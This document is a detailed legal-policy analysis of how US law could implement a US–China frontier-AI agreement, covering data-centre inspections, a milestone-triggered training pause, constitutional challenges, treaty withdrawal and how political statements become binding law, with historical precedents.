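The nuclear act also includes a rule meant to reassure companies. Under the U.S. Code, staff from the federal environmental, mine safety and workplace safety agencies may not join visits to private sites, so an owner need not fear that a nuclear inspection will lead to a fine for an unrelated violation, such as a blocked fire exit.

| | Chemical weapons act (1998) | Nuclear protocol act (2006) |
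|---|---|---|
| Owner refuses entry | Administrative warrant for routine visits; criminal warrant for challenge inspections | Administrative warrant; for some visits at two hours' notice or less, neither warrant nor consent if the Constitution allows |
| Research data | Excluded unless the convention requires it | Excluded unless the protocol requires it |
| National security | President may refuse any inspection | Sensitive Defense and Energy sites excluded in advance |

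An AI agreement that copied the nuclear exclusion would lose much of its value. The IAEA does not need to see American warheads, because the United States may lawfully have them. But the pause in the worked example would also cover the armed forces, so if each government excluded its military data centres, it could move a forbidden training run into one of them.

### What inspectors at a data centre would need

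Suppose an American AI passes the milestone and Chinese inspectors have 30 days to enter a named private data centre. They would need visas, American escorts and an exemption from export controls for what they see. They would also need consent or a warrant. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that even federal workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business turns them away. It makes exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing, but AI is not yet one of them.

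The nuclear act's warrants are a better model than criminal warrants, because reaching the milestone is not a crime and gives no reason to suspect the data centre's owner of one. The act allows a warrant if officials chose the site under a reasonable plan "based upon specific neutral criteria" (U.S. Code). For AI, the criteria could be that someone has passed the milestone and that the data centre has enough chips to exceed the compute limit.

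The warrant would have to cover several companies, because developers often rent their computing capacity. The building's owner may control the doors and power meters while the developer controls the records of what the chips are doing. Other customers may use the same building, and federal law limits when a provider can hand over their emails and files. The statute should let inspectors check how the chips are being used without opening those customers' data.

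Inspectors would also have to stay much longer than they do at a chemical plant. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to chips to tell whether someone is training a new model or only running an existing one. For many chemical plants, the 1998 act allows one routine inspection a year. A warrant for a short visit would be of little use in a 90-day pause, since the owner could restart training when the inspectors left. Congress would have to authorize inspectors to stay or to leave sealed monitoring equipment behind.

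The exclusion of research data is harder to adapt. The records of a training run are research data, and they may be the best evidence of whether the developer has stopped. The agreement would have to list what inspectors can see, perhaps power use, network traffic and summaries of which jobs ran on which chips. They should not see model weights or source code. Some cheating might then go unnoticed, but few senators would vote to give the Chinese government access to the weights of the best American model.

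Under the chemical weapons model, the US government would also have to compensate a developer for leaked secrets, which could be worth billions of dollars if the developer is a leading one. Congress might cap the compensation, but a developer could challenge the cap as unconstitutional. Inspectors from third countries might be easier to accept than inspectors sent by China, although Beijing would trust their findings less.

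### Lawsuits against a training limit

A developer ordered to pause would probably go to court the same day and ask the judge to suspend the order until the case was over. The ruling on that request could matter more than the final decision, because a 90-day pause might end before any appeal did. Congress could reduce the delay by sending all challenges directly to one appeals court with a short deadline, as it did in the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market.

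**Lack of authority.** The developer's best argument would be that no law lets officials stop its training run. Without a new statute, the developer would probably win, as the steel seizure and tariff cases suggest. If Congress passed one, this argument would be limited to whether the secretary of commerce had followed the statute, for example by using the agreed test.

**Taking of property.** The Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A short pause is unlikely to count as a taking. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. AI developers would also keep their chips and could use them for other work. A pause lasting years would be more likely to count.

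The government could owe developers more compensation for inspections than for the pause. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organizers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. A 90-day stay by foreign inspectors in a data centre would look rather similar. The Court made an exception for reasonable inspections that the government requires in return for a licence or permit, so Congress could strengthen the government's defence by licensing very large data centres. Even if the owner won, the usual remedy would be money, and the inspection could continue.

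**Free speech.** Some courts have treated computer code as speech, and developers would argue that training a model is part of creating that speech. A limit on compute has a good chance of surviving this challenge because it applies regardless of the model's output. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted the government's concern about China's access to Americans' data. A developer would argue that TikTok could have continued under a new owner, whereas a pause would stop the work itself.

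Limits on research would be much harder to defend. Scher and colleagues want governments to prohibit research that would move AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. If the prohibition covered publishing a paper about an algorithm, the government would be restricting speech because of its content.

An international promise would not make such a restriction constitutional. Mulligan cites *Boos v. Barry* (1988), in which the Supreme Court repeated that no agreement can free Congress or the president from constitutional limits. The Court struck down a ban on displaying signs near a foreign embassy if they would bring that country's government into disrepute. It did so even though the US government cited its international duty to protect the dignity of embassies.

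The form of the agreement therefore matters mostly for the first lawsuit. The table assumes a compulsory pause of 90 days.

| Basis for the pause | No legal authority | Taking or free speech |
|---|---|---|
| Political commitment or sole executive agreement, no new statute | Developer probably wins | The court may not need to decide |
| Treaty that is not self-executing, no statute | Developer probably wins, and can cite the treaty against the president | The court may not need to decide |
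| Self-executing treaty, no statute | Uncertain | Government probably wins |
| Any of these forms with a clear statute, or a congressional-executive agreement that contains one | Government probably wins | Government probably wins |

### Domestic law for the worked example

Notification requires the least new law. The statute proposed earlier would already make developers report the milestone and let officials pass the information to China. Congress would need to add a duty to run the agreed test and an exemption from public release, like the one in the 1998 act.

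Inspections require a longer statute. The clause proposed earlier, which only requires owners to admit inspectors, would be vulnerable to legal challenge without a warrant procedure. Congress would also have to fund escorts, set rules on what inspectors may record and create a way to compensate companies for leaks. To meet the 30-day deadline, officials should ask for consent as soon as the developer reports the milestone and, if the owner refuses, apply for a warrant within about a week.

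The pause needs an order that developers have reason to obey. The nuclear act sets civil penalties of up to $25,000 for each violation, and each day of obstruction counts separately. That is less than the price of one advanced chip in 2025, judging by the figures that Scher and colleagues give, so a developer close to a breakthrough might treat it as a small fee. The invented statute could add:

> 7. A developer that trains above the limit during a pause must pay a civil penalty of three times the market price of the computing capacity it used. An executive who knowingly orders such training commits a crime.
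> 8. The secretary may ask a federal court to order the developer to stop.
> 9. The pause applies to US developers and the companies they control, wherever their computers are.

The last clause is necessary because courts presume that US statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Without the clause, a developer could obey the pause in Texas and continue the same training run in a data centre it rents overseas.

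## Withdrawal and how long each form lasts

A duty triggered by an AI milestone matters only if the agreement is still in force when an AI reaches that milestone, which may take years. In current practice, a US president can withdraw the country from almost any international commitment without a vote in Congress. The form of the commitment mostly affects how long the president has to wait and what US law remains afterwards.

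### Who can end each form

A political commitment is the easiest form to leave. The president can abandon it in a speech, as Donald Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Even if the text calls for six months' notice, the president is not legally required to give it.

Mulligan reports a consensus that a president who can make a sole executive agreement alone can also end it alone. But the agreement binds the United States internationally, so he has to follow its exit clause, which sets how and when a party may leave. If the clause requires a year's notice, the US–China duties continue for that year, and a milestone reached in the eleventh month still triggers them.

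When a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention generally lets a party leave only if the others consent, if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A party can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee. In the worked example, an AI that automates research would be very unlikely to count, because the parties foresee it.

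Congress can write exit terms into the statute behind a congressional-executive agreement. The 1948 law on joining the World Health Organization, for example, provides for withdrawal on one year's notice. Trump gave notice in 2020, but Joe Biden cancelled it before the withdrawal took effect. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left a year later.

If the statute approving an agreement does not restrict withdrawal, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel thinks the president can withdraw without Congress's consent. It took this view of NAFTA in 2018. Critics replied that ending a trade agreement regulates foreign commerce, a power the Constitution gives to Congress. Nobody tested the opinion in court, because a new agreement replaced NAFTA.

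One advantage of involving Congress is that leaving an agreement does not repeal the statute that carries it out. Under the worked example's invented statute, the secretary of commerce would still have to order the pause after the president had withdrawn, unless Congress changed the law. But the pause in that statute ends with a joint review, which China would no longer attend. Congress should therefore add a fallback, such as a 90-day pause that applies only while China observes a similar one.

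### Goldwater v. Carter

The Constitution sets out a procedure for making treaties but none for ending them. Congress ended four treaties with France by statute in 1798, and for most of the nineteenth century presidents withdrew from treaties with the approval of Congress or the Senate. In the twentieth century, presidents increasingly withdrew without that approval.

The best-known challenge came after Jimmy Carter recognized the government in Beijing and gave notice that he would end the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing argument, and no single reason won a majority:

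- Four justices, led by William Rehnquist, thought this was a political question for the president and Congress to settle.
- Lewis Powell thought the dispute was not ready for a court, because the Senate had not formally opposed Carter.
- Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but gave no reasons.
- William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, but only because the president has the power to recognize foreign governments.
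- Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted to hear full argument first.

The decision left open whether a president can leave a treaty when Congress has forbidden it. The justices also did not have to consider whether a president can ignore an exit clause, because Carter had given the year's notice the treaty required. Federal trial courts later relied on Rehnquist's reasoning to dismiss challenges to withdrawals by Ronald Reagan and George W. Bush.

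Powell's opinion suggests that a court might hear a case if Congress had already objected. In a 2012 dispute over passports, the Supreme Court also held that judges can decide whether a statute intrudes on the president's powers over foreign affairs. A plaintiff would still have to show an injury, and American developers would be unlikely to sue over a withdrawal that freed them from a pause.

### Congress's attempts to limit exit

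The Treaty on Open Skies lets its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. A law passed in December 2019 required the executive branch to notify Congress at least 120 days before giving the other members notice of withdrawal. The Trump administration gave the other members notice in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and the United States left that November.

In between, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the requirement unconstitutional. According to Mulligan, this was the first time the executive branch had claimed that the president alone has the power to leave treaties and that Congress cannot restrict it. The opinion binds executive officials but not the courts, and some scholars think it overstates the president's power.

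In December 2023, Congress barred the president from leaving the North Atlantic Treaty, which created NATO, unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it. Congress also prohibited spending on a withdrawal. Marco Rubio, now the secretary of state, was one of the law's main sponsors. The Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning implies that the law is unconstitutional, and the courts do not appear to have tested it. Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026) quotes Sue Biniaz, a lawyer who helped design the Paris Agreement, as expecting debate over whether any such law is constitutional.

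Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agreement, and it might make a president hesitate. Relying on the spending ban would be unwise, because sending Beijing a withdrawal letter costs almost nothing.

### Paris, the climate convention and New START

Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 as an executive agreement. Its exit clause bars a party from giving notice for the first three years and then requires a one-year wait. Trump said in 2017 that the United States would leave, but he could not give notice until November 2019, so the country remained a party until the day after the 2020 election. Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again 30 days later.

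Trump again gave formal notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2025, and the exit took effect exactly a year later (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2025). The agreement's three-year bar on withdrawal had already expired under Biden. Members of the House pressed for a return at the climate summit in November 2026 (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026), but only a president can rejoin.

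The Paris Agreement shows that an executive agreement does little to bind the next president, but that an exit clause can delay withdrawal for years. Its clause kept the United States in the agreement for all but the last eleven weeks of Trump's first term.

The Senate consented to the 1992 **UN climate convention** by 92 votes to 0, according to Carbon Brief, but that did not stop Trump from ordering withdrawal from it and 65 other international bodies in January 2026. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the depositary's notice, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). The United States is still a party in early December 2026, but it had already stopped doing much of what the convention requires in 2025, when it did not report its emissions or send a delegation to the annual summit.

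The Senate's vote may matter more for rejoining. Jean Galbraith, a law professor, argues that the Senate's 1992 consent still stands, so a future president could rejoin without a new vote. Hathaway told Carbon Brief that the case for this is very strong, noting that Carter took the country back into the International Labour Organization in 1980 without asking Congress. Others disagree, and no court has ruled on the question. If Galbraith is right, later presidents could rejoin a treaty the Senate had approved, but this would do little for an AI pause, since the milestone could pass while the country was out.

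**New START**, the US–Russian nuclear treaty, ended without either side withdrawing. The text the Senate approved in 2010 allowed an extension of up to five years, so Biden extended the treaty in February 2021 without another vote. Two years later Russia suspended its participation, which the treaty did not provide for. Russia accused the United States of not complying (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). It said it would keep to the weapons limits but stopped cooperating on inspections and data exchanges. The treaty expired in February 2026.

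A Senate vote could not change Russia's decision. The expiry shows that a fixed-term treaty can end before the event that would trigger a conditional duty in it. Negotiators can reduce that risk by asking the Senate to approve several extensions at the start.

### Do treaties last longer?

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared how long treaties and executive agreements last, using 7,966 agreements that appeared in the State Department's list *Treaties in Force* between 1982 and 2012. He used survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how long patients live, and counted an agreement as ended when it dropped off the list. His models controlled for differences between presidents, subjects and partner countries, and for the president's level of support in the Senate.

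Treaties lasted longer than executive agreements in every version of Nyarko's analysis. For a typical case, a defence agreement with Mexico under Reagan, the estimates imply that about 14 percent of treaties and 40 percent of executive agreements would end within the study period. Nyarko also gives figures of 15 and 50 percent, but these are cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over time and overstate the share of agreements that end. The result held when he left out as many as a tenth of the agreements, starting with the shortest-lived, in case they were sole executive agreements.

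However, the choice of form isn't random. Presidents may choose treaties for promises they already mean to keep, in which case the form reveals their commitment without adding to it. Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, suggests that presidents or senators may insist on a treaty when an agreement has large benefits or costs, and that such agreements may last longer whatever their form. He also points out that the list does not show why an agreement ended, and that an agreement can stay on the list while a party ignores it.

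Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko did not account for how long the governments wanted each agreement to last. The United States made four agreements on food sales with Taiwan in the 1950s and 1960s, changing the quantities each time. A study like Nyarko's would count the end of each one as a failure, even though the cooperation continued. Among the 76 US agreements in Koremenos's sample, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end.

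These objections make it hard to say how much of the gap, if any, comes from the legal form. A half-hearted promise on AI probably won't last longer just because the president sends it to the Senate. China might still learn something about the president from his willingness to fight for 67 votes, but it would learn less about his successor, who is more likely to withdraw.

### The odds of lasting until the milestone

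If the chance that either government withdraws is the same every year, *p*, the commitment survives *n* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 5 percent a year, for example, the chance of surviving three years is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent.

The rates in this table are illustrative, not forecasts. The last column adds an exit clause like the Paris Agreement's, under which a party must wait three years before giving notice of withdrawal and another year before the withdrawal takes effect.

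| Chance of withdrawal each year | In force after 3 years | In force after 8 years | In force after 8 years, with the Paris clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 66% | 81% |
| 15% | 61% | 27% | 52% |

With the Paris clause, the commitment is certain to be legally in force at the three-year mark. To be out by year eight, a government would have to give notice between years three and seven, so only the risk of notice in those four years counts.

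Both rates are much higher than Nyarko's estimates, which work out to roughly 0.5 percent a year for treaties and 1.7 percent for executive agreements. But his data include many routine agreements that later presidents had no reason to attack, whereas a promise to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would be a campaign issue.

The risk of withdrawal would also vary from year to year, with a jump when a new president takes office. An agreement signed in 2027 would go through one inauguration before a 2030 milestone and two before a 2035 milestone.

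### Exit conditions for an AI agreement

In a July 2026 paper, Finke considers when governments should relax or end an agreement that caps the compute used to train AI. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, but that some countries that could still develop advanced AI have not. Finke reviewed the exit terms of earlier agreements on weapons and the environment and found no agreement that would end once it achieved a stated goal. The terms mainly cover countries that want to leave early.

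He then graded seven approaches. "Accuracy" means how well the condition tracks whether AI has become safe enough, and "sovereignty" means how much freedom it leaves each government.

| Condition for relaxing or leaving | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
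| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Parties specify the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

The grades are Finke's own judgments. He considers accuracy the most important criterion. Only progress in preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores high on it, but nobody yet knows how to define enough progress. He therefore recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organization to propose the conditions. If the parties cannot agree on the conditions within the five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it expire.

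In the meantime, a country could withdraw on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider started building one, the signatories would have time to respond. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

A five-year term makes sense for Finke's agreement, because its cap applies from the first day. It works badly for the worked example, where the pause begins only at a milestone eight years away, so the agreement would expire before the pause took effect.

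### Leaving just before the milestone

In the worked example, a government is tempted to withdraw when it learns that its own developer is about to pass the milestone. Its companies have to stop training if it stays, but if it withdraws in time, it can keep its lead without breaking any law.

The United States would probably face this temptation first. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose a US developer's internal tests in May suggest that its AI will pass in October. With a four-month notice period, the president could give notice in May and the United States would be free of the agreement in September. Giving notice would also alert Beijing that an American company was close, which could start the race the agreement was meant to prevent.

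These invented clauses would make a last-minute exit harder:

> 1. A Party may withdraw on 12 months' written notice, but may not give notice in the first three years.
> 2. If an AI passes the milestone before a withdrawal takes effect, the withdrawing Party remains bound until the pause and the joint review end.
> 3. If a Party cancels its notice, any later notice starts a new period.
> 4. A Party may withdraw on four months' notice if it presents credible evidence that a developer in a third country is close to the milestone. Paragraph 2 still applies.

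The 12 months matter because a developer may be able to predict the milestone a few months ahead but probably not a year ahead. The second paragraph has a precedent in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, under which a country at war when its withdrawal notice runs out remains bound until the war ends. But no country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, so this rule has never restrained a government that had much to lose.

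The third paragraph comes from North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1993, North Korea gave the required three months' notice, then suspended that notice with one day left. When it withdrew in 2003, it argued that it had to wait only one more day.

Stricter clauses could lose votes in the Senate. Finke expects governments to want a plausible way out, since their views of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. The fourth paragraph provides a way out if a third country overtakes both sides, the danger that would worry senators most. If the United States or China stopped complying, as Russia did with New START, the clauses would make that a breach but could not prevent it.

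Negotiators could also make leaving the agreement less attractive by requiring developers in both countries to pause whenever either side passed the threshold for a pause. The leader would then keep most of its advantage during the pause and have less to gain from leaving. This change would also remove the likely objection in Congress to a one-sided pause.

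## Turning a political statement into a binding duty

Notice periods and exit clauses protect only promises that governments have already made binding, and the United States and China have made no binding promise to each other on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement. Any binding duty will probably have to develop from political commitments like the incident channel. This could happen even if supporters cannot find the 67 senators needed to approve a treaty, because the United States has given legal effect to several political commitments without asking the Senate to approve one.

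The resulting legal acts differ in whether they create binding obligations to other countries, whether officials can enforce them at home, and whether they take effect only after a stated event. The pause in the worked example needs all three features.

### Missile exports: a statute

In April 1987 the United States and six allies announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of guidelines for restricting exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and of the technology to build them. Each government promised to apply the guidelines through its own export laws, without signing a treaty.

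Congress added penalties in a defence authorization act that George H. W. Bush signed in November 1990. The act needed only ordinary majorities in both houses. If the president determines that a foreign company has knowingly traded in the listed items in violation of the act, the United States must generally refuse it certain contracts and export licences for at least two years. The act also penalizes American exporters, and the president can waive penalties on national security grounds. Officials could now enforce the guidelines against companies once the president had made a determination, but the guidelines still did not bind the governments under international law.

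The act defines the regime as a "policy statement" and any later amendments to it. When the member governments revise their list, what the American penalties cover can change without another vote in Congress. An AI statute could refer in the same way to a test that the United States and China keep up to date. Given the methyl bromide ruling, having the secretary of commerce adopt each revision would be safer.

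The United States soon used the law against China. In June 1991 it penalized two Chinese companies over missile technology for Pakistan, and it lifted the penalties the following March after Beijing promised to follow the guidelines. It imposed new penalties in 1993 and lifted them after a joint statement in October 1994. Here the US statute came first and led to political promises from China.

### Bank capital: agency rules

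The Basel Committee is a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from the main economies, and its decisions have no legal force. In December 2010, after the financial crisis, it published the Basel III standards, under which banks should fund more of their lending with shareholders' money so that they can absorb losses.

In June 2012, three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, proposed rules to match the Basel capital standards, and they adopted the rules in July 2013. Congress did not vote on the rules because it had already passed a statute in 1983, five years before the first Basel standards, that required regulators to set minimum capital levels.

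The rules bind American banks and contain an automatic trigger. A bank needs high-quality capital worth at least 4.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 percent. If its ratio falls below 7 percent, limits on dividends and bonuses apply, and they tighten as the ratio drops. Regulators can also require a second buffer from the largest banks when they judge that lending is growing dangerously fast, but the Federal Reserve kept it at zero through 2024. Drafters of an AI milestone should consider whether its trigger depends on a published number or on an official declaring a problem.

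Basel III created no duty between governments, so regulators could decline to adopt it. The Basel Committee finished the last part of the standards in 2017. American regulators proposed rules to implement that part in July 2023, but banks campaigned hard against them, and the regulators had not issued a final version by the end of 2025.

### Ship searches: bilateral agreements

In December 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen, then had to let it go because they had no legal grounds to seize the cargo. Five months later George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative, an effort to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and the means to deliver them. Eleven countries, including the United States, published its principles in September 2003. The principles were political commitments and gave nobody a new right to board a ship.

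The Bush administration obtained that right by making agreements with countries whose flags many merchant ships fly. Liberia signed in February 2004 and Panama in May, and nine more countries had followed by 2010. If US officials suspect a Liberian ship in international waters, they ask Liberia for permission to board. If Liberia does not answer within two hours of acknowledging the request, the officials may treat its silence as consent. These were executive agreements, so the Senate did not vote on them.

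The resulting duties are binding between states but apply only on request. The agreements required little new enforcement at home because they mostly concern foreign ships, which US forces could already board with the flag country's permission. Liberia and Panama also had much less bargaining power than China, which has never joined the initiative.

Governments put similar boarding procedures into a treaty protocol in October 2005. The Senate consented to the protocol in 2008, as it did to the two agreements on nuclear terrorism, but Congress did not pass implementing legislation for any of the three until 2015. The United States and Liberia signed their agreement five months after the statement of principles.

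### The Iran deal: a Security Council resolution

In July 2015 Iran promised the United States, five other powers and the European Union that it would limit its nuclear programme, and they promised to lift sanctions in return. The deal was a political commitment. When a member of a House committee asked why it was not a treaty, Secretary of State John Kerry said it had become "physically impossible" to get treaties through the Senate.

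Congress had already claimed a role in May 2015, when it passed the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate and 400 to 25 in the House. The act covers any US agreement related to Iran's nuclear programme "regardless of the form it takes", as the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) explains. The president may not relax statutory sanctions during the review period. If Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval, the agreement survives, but the president still cannot relax those sanctions.

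In September 2015 opponents of the Iran nuclear deal won 58 votes to end debate on a resolution disapproving it, two short of the 60 they needed. Barack Obama could therefore go ahead with the support of 42 senators, whereas a treaty would have required 67.

The binding part came from the UN Security Council, which had unanimously adopted Resolution 2231 on 20 July, six days after the deal. The American ambassador voted on the president's instructions, before Congress had finished its review. The resolution provided for an end to earlier UN sanctions but included a trigger, usually called "snapback", to bring them back. UN News (2025) describes how it worked:

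1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that another has seriously failed to perform.
2. Within 30 days, the Council votes on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
3. If that resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically.

Normally a permanent member can protect a friendly country by vetoing sanctions. Here a veto could only stop the sanctions relief from continuing, so Russia and China had no way to keep the relief in place.

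Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 without a vote in Congress and restored American sanctions. His administration tried to use the trigger in August 2020 but failed, because most Council members thought that a country that had left the deal could no longer invoke the trigger.

Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal. They invoked the trigger on 28 August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records that the resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. Scoop's *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions* (2025) reported that a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. The sanctions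 returned on 27 September, three weeks before the trigger was due to expire.

The binding procedure for automatically restoring sanctions still worked after ten years, although the United States had left the political deal in less than three. But Russia and China refused to recognize the restored sanctions, so the procedure did not guarantee that every country would apply them.

The resolution also did little to hold the United States to its own promise. In 1976 a federal appeals court had held that a Council resolution on Namibia was not self-executing. A 1945 statute lets the president apply the Council's economic sanctions at home, but it concerns dealings with foreign countries, so it would not cover an AI training run in Texas.

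### The review act in 2026

The Islamabad memorandum of June 2026 was supposed to follow the same path. Its text (Iran Watch, *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding*, 2026) gives the two sides 60 days, extendable by mutual agreement, to negotiate a final deal, and provides that a binding Security Council resolution will endorse it. By November, according to *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), the two countries had instead settled into a "frozen war" of rival blockades.

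The memorandum also tested the 2015 review act. Trump signed the memorandum on 17 June and sent it to Congress the next day. Four days later, the Treasury paused sanctions on Iranian oil. Orde Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, argues in the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding* that the pause appears to have violated the act's 30-day waiting period. The administration was apparently relying on a Justice Department opinion that it had not shared with Congress. Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn't the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the act.

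However, before the text became public, the Congressional Research Service noted that a promise to negotiate nuclear limits later might arguably fall outside the act. An article in Just Security accepted that the act applied but treated it as an obstacle to badly needed diplomacy, because it delayed the promised relief by about 35 days.

Congress could write a similar review act for AI deals with China, whatever their form. Congress would need something to withhold, most obviously looser chip export controls. But a president who thinks the act does not apply may go ahead anyway, as Trump did in June.

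### What each route produced

| Case | From statement to legal act | Votes needed in Congress | Binding between states? | Enforceable at home? | Conditional on an event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile regime | April 1987 to November 1990 | Majorities in both houses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Basel III | December 2010 to July 2013 | None, because of the 1983 statute | No | Yes | Yes, for the buffers |
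| Ship searches | September 2003 to February 2004 | None | Yes, with each partner | Mostly under existing law | Yes |
| Iran deal | 14 to 20 July 2015 | None for the resolution; opponents could block US sanctions relief by statute | Yes for the UN sanctions; the US promise of relief stayed political | UN sanctions, under existing law | Yes |

None of these legal acts needed the votes of 67 senators, so political commitments can acquire legal effect without ratification. But none forced an American industry to stop work under a duty owed to a rival. The missile penalties, the ship searches and the Iran sanctions fell mainly on foreigners. Basel III did burden powerful American companies, so it is the closest comparison for a pause. However, bank regulators had held the necessary power since 1983, and no agency has comparable power over AI training.

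### Do statements lead to law or replace it?

People who favour modest AI statements can argue that these make binding law easier to adopt later. The missile regime supports this argument. By 1990 the allies had already agreed on a technical list, so Congress could attach penalties to it without deciding which rocket parts mattered. The Basel standards do too, because they gave American regulators worked-out numbers and some assurance that foreign banks would face similar rules.

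The opposing claim is that a political statement reduces the pressure for anything stronger. Leaders hold a ceremony, the public assumes that someone has dealt with the problem, and the harder negotiation never starts. MIRI had a related worry when it chose to ask for a full treaty. The missile regime also lends this claim some support, since it is still non-binding between its members after almost forty years.

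The Iran deal is harder to classify. In 2015, the realistic alternative to a political commitment was probably no deal at all, since 58 senators had voted to move against the deal, though critics can say that Obama's choice let Trump leave so easily. The ship-boarding protocol is also weaker evidence than it looks, because governments had begun work on it before Bush announced his initiative and might have finished it without him.

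Four cases are too few to settle the argument, especially when a legal act is known to have followed in each. A fair test would start from a large set of political commitments, such as those in the databases that Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway built, and count how many led to law. Nobody seems to have done this. The count would have to include failures like the first US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. That channel did not continue after the change of administration, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

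The cases suggest that the wording of a statement matters less than whether someone with legal power wants to use it. Congress wanted to punish missile exporters, and the bank regulators had just been through a financial crisis. A serious AI incident might create similar pressure, and officials would then use the definitions and procedures that already existed.

### The incident channel

The two governments published nearly identical wording on the incident channel. In both statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the countries agree to "establish a bilateral communication channel". Scott Bessent has since said the channel is for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,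 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the governments have not publicly explained who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert.

A short executive agreement could fill these gaps and make the duty to warn binding. A good model is the September 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. It took effect on signature, without a Senate vote. An AI version would need to define an incident, set a deadline and name an office on each side that must answer. A new administration could still withdraw from the agreement, but it could not let the channel lapse by leaving a job unfilled.

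The definition would have to mention the milestone expressly. Stan reported that the US proposal in talks before the September summit concerned AI incidents that count as national security threats. An AI that automates research as its developer planned is not obviously an incident.

The main obstacle is in the White House. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Officials who hold that view may resist even a binding duty to answer the phone, though such a duty falls far short of global governance.

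Congress could also limit a president's ability to turn a political statement into a binding duty. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has previously barred presidents from joining certain types of agreement without Senate approval or statutory authority.

### The military statements

The statements on military AI are harder to make binding because a binding version might limit American weapons, which would bring it under the arms control provision at 22 U.S.C. 2573. A promise that a human will decide on any use of nuclear weapons would probably avoid that provision because it doesn't limit the weapons. Bessent's broad version of the November understanding could rule out whole classes of autonomous drones and would be much more likely to need congressional approval.

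Congress could also create a binding duty through domestic law. In December 2024, a month after the Lima meeting, the annual defence act declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The meeting probably did not prompt the provision, because members of Congress had proposed similar language since 2023. The provision is only a statement of policy, but Congress could turn it into a prohibition in a later defence act.

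| Statement | Next legal act | Who could take it | What would block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel (September 2026) | Executive agreement with a definition, a deadline and named offices | The president | White House reluctance; fear of revealing secrets |
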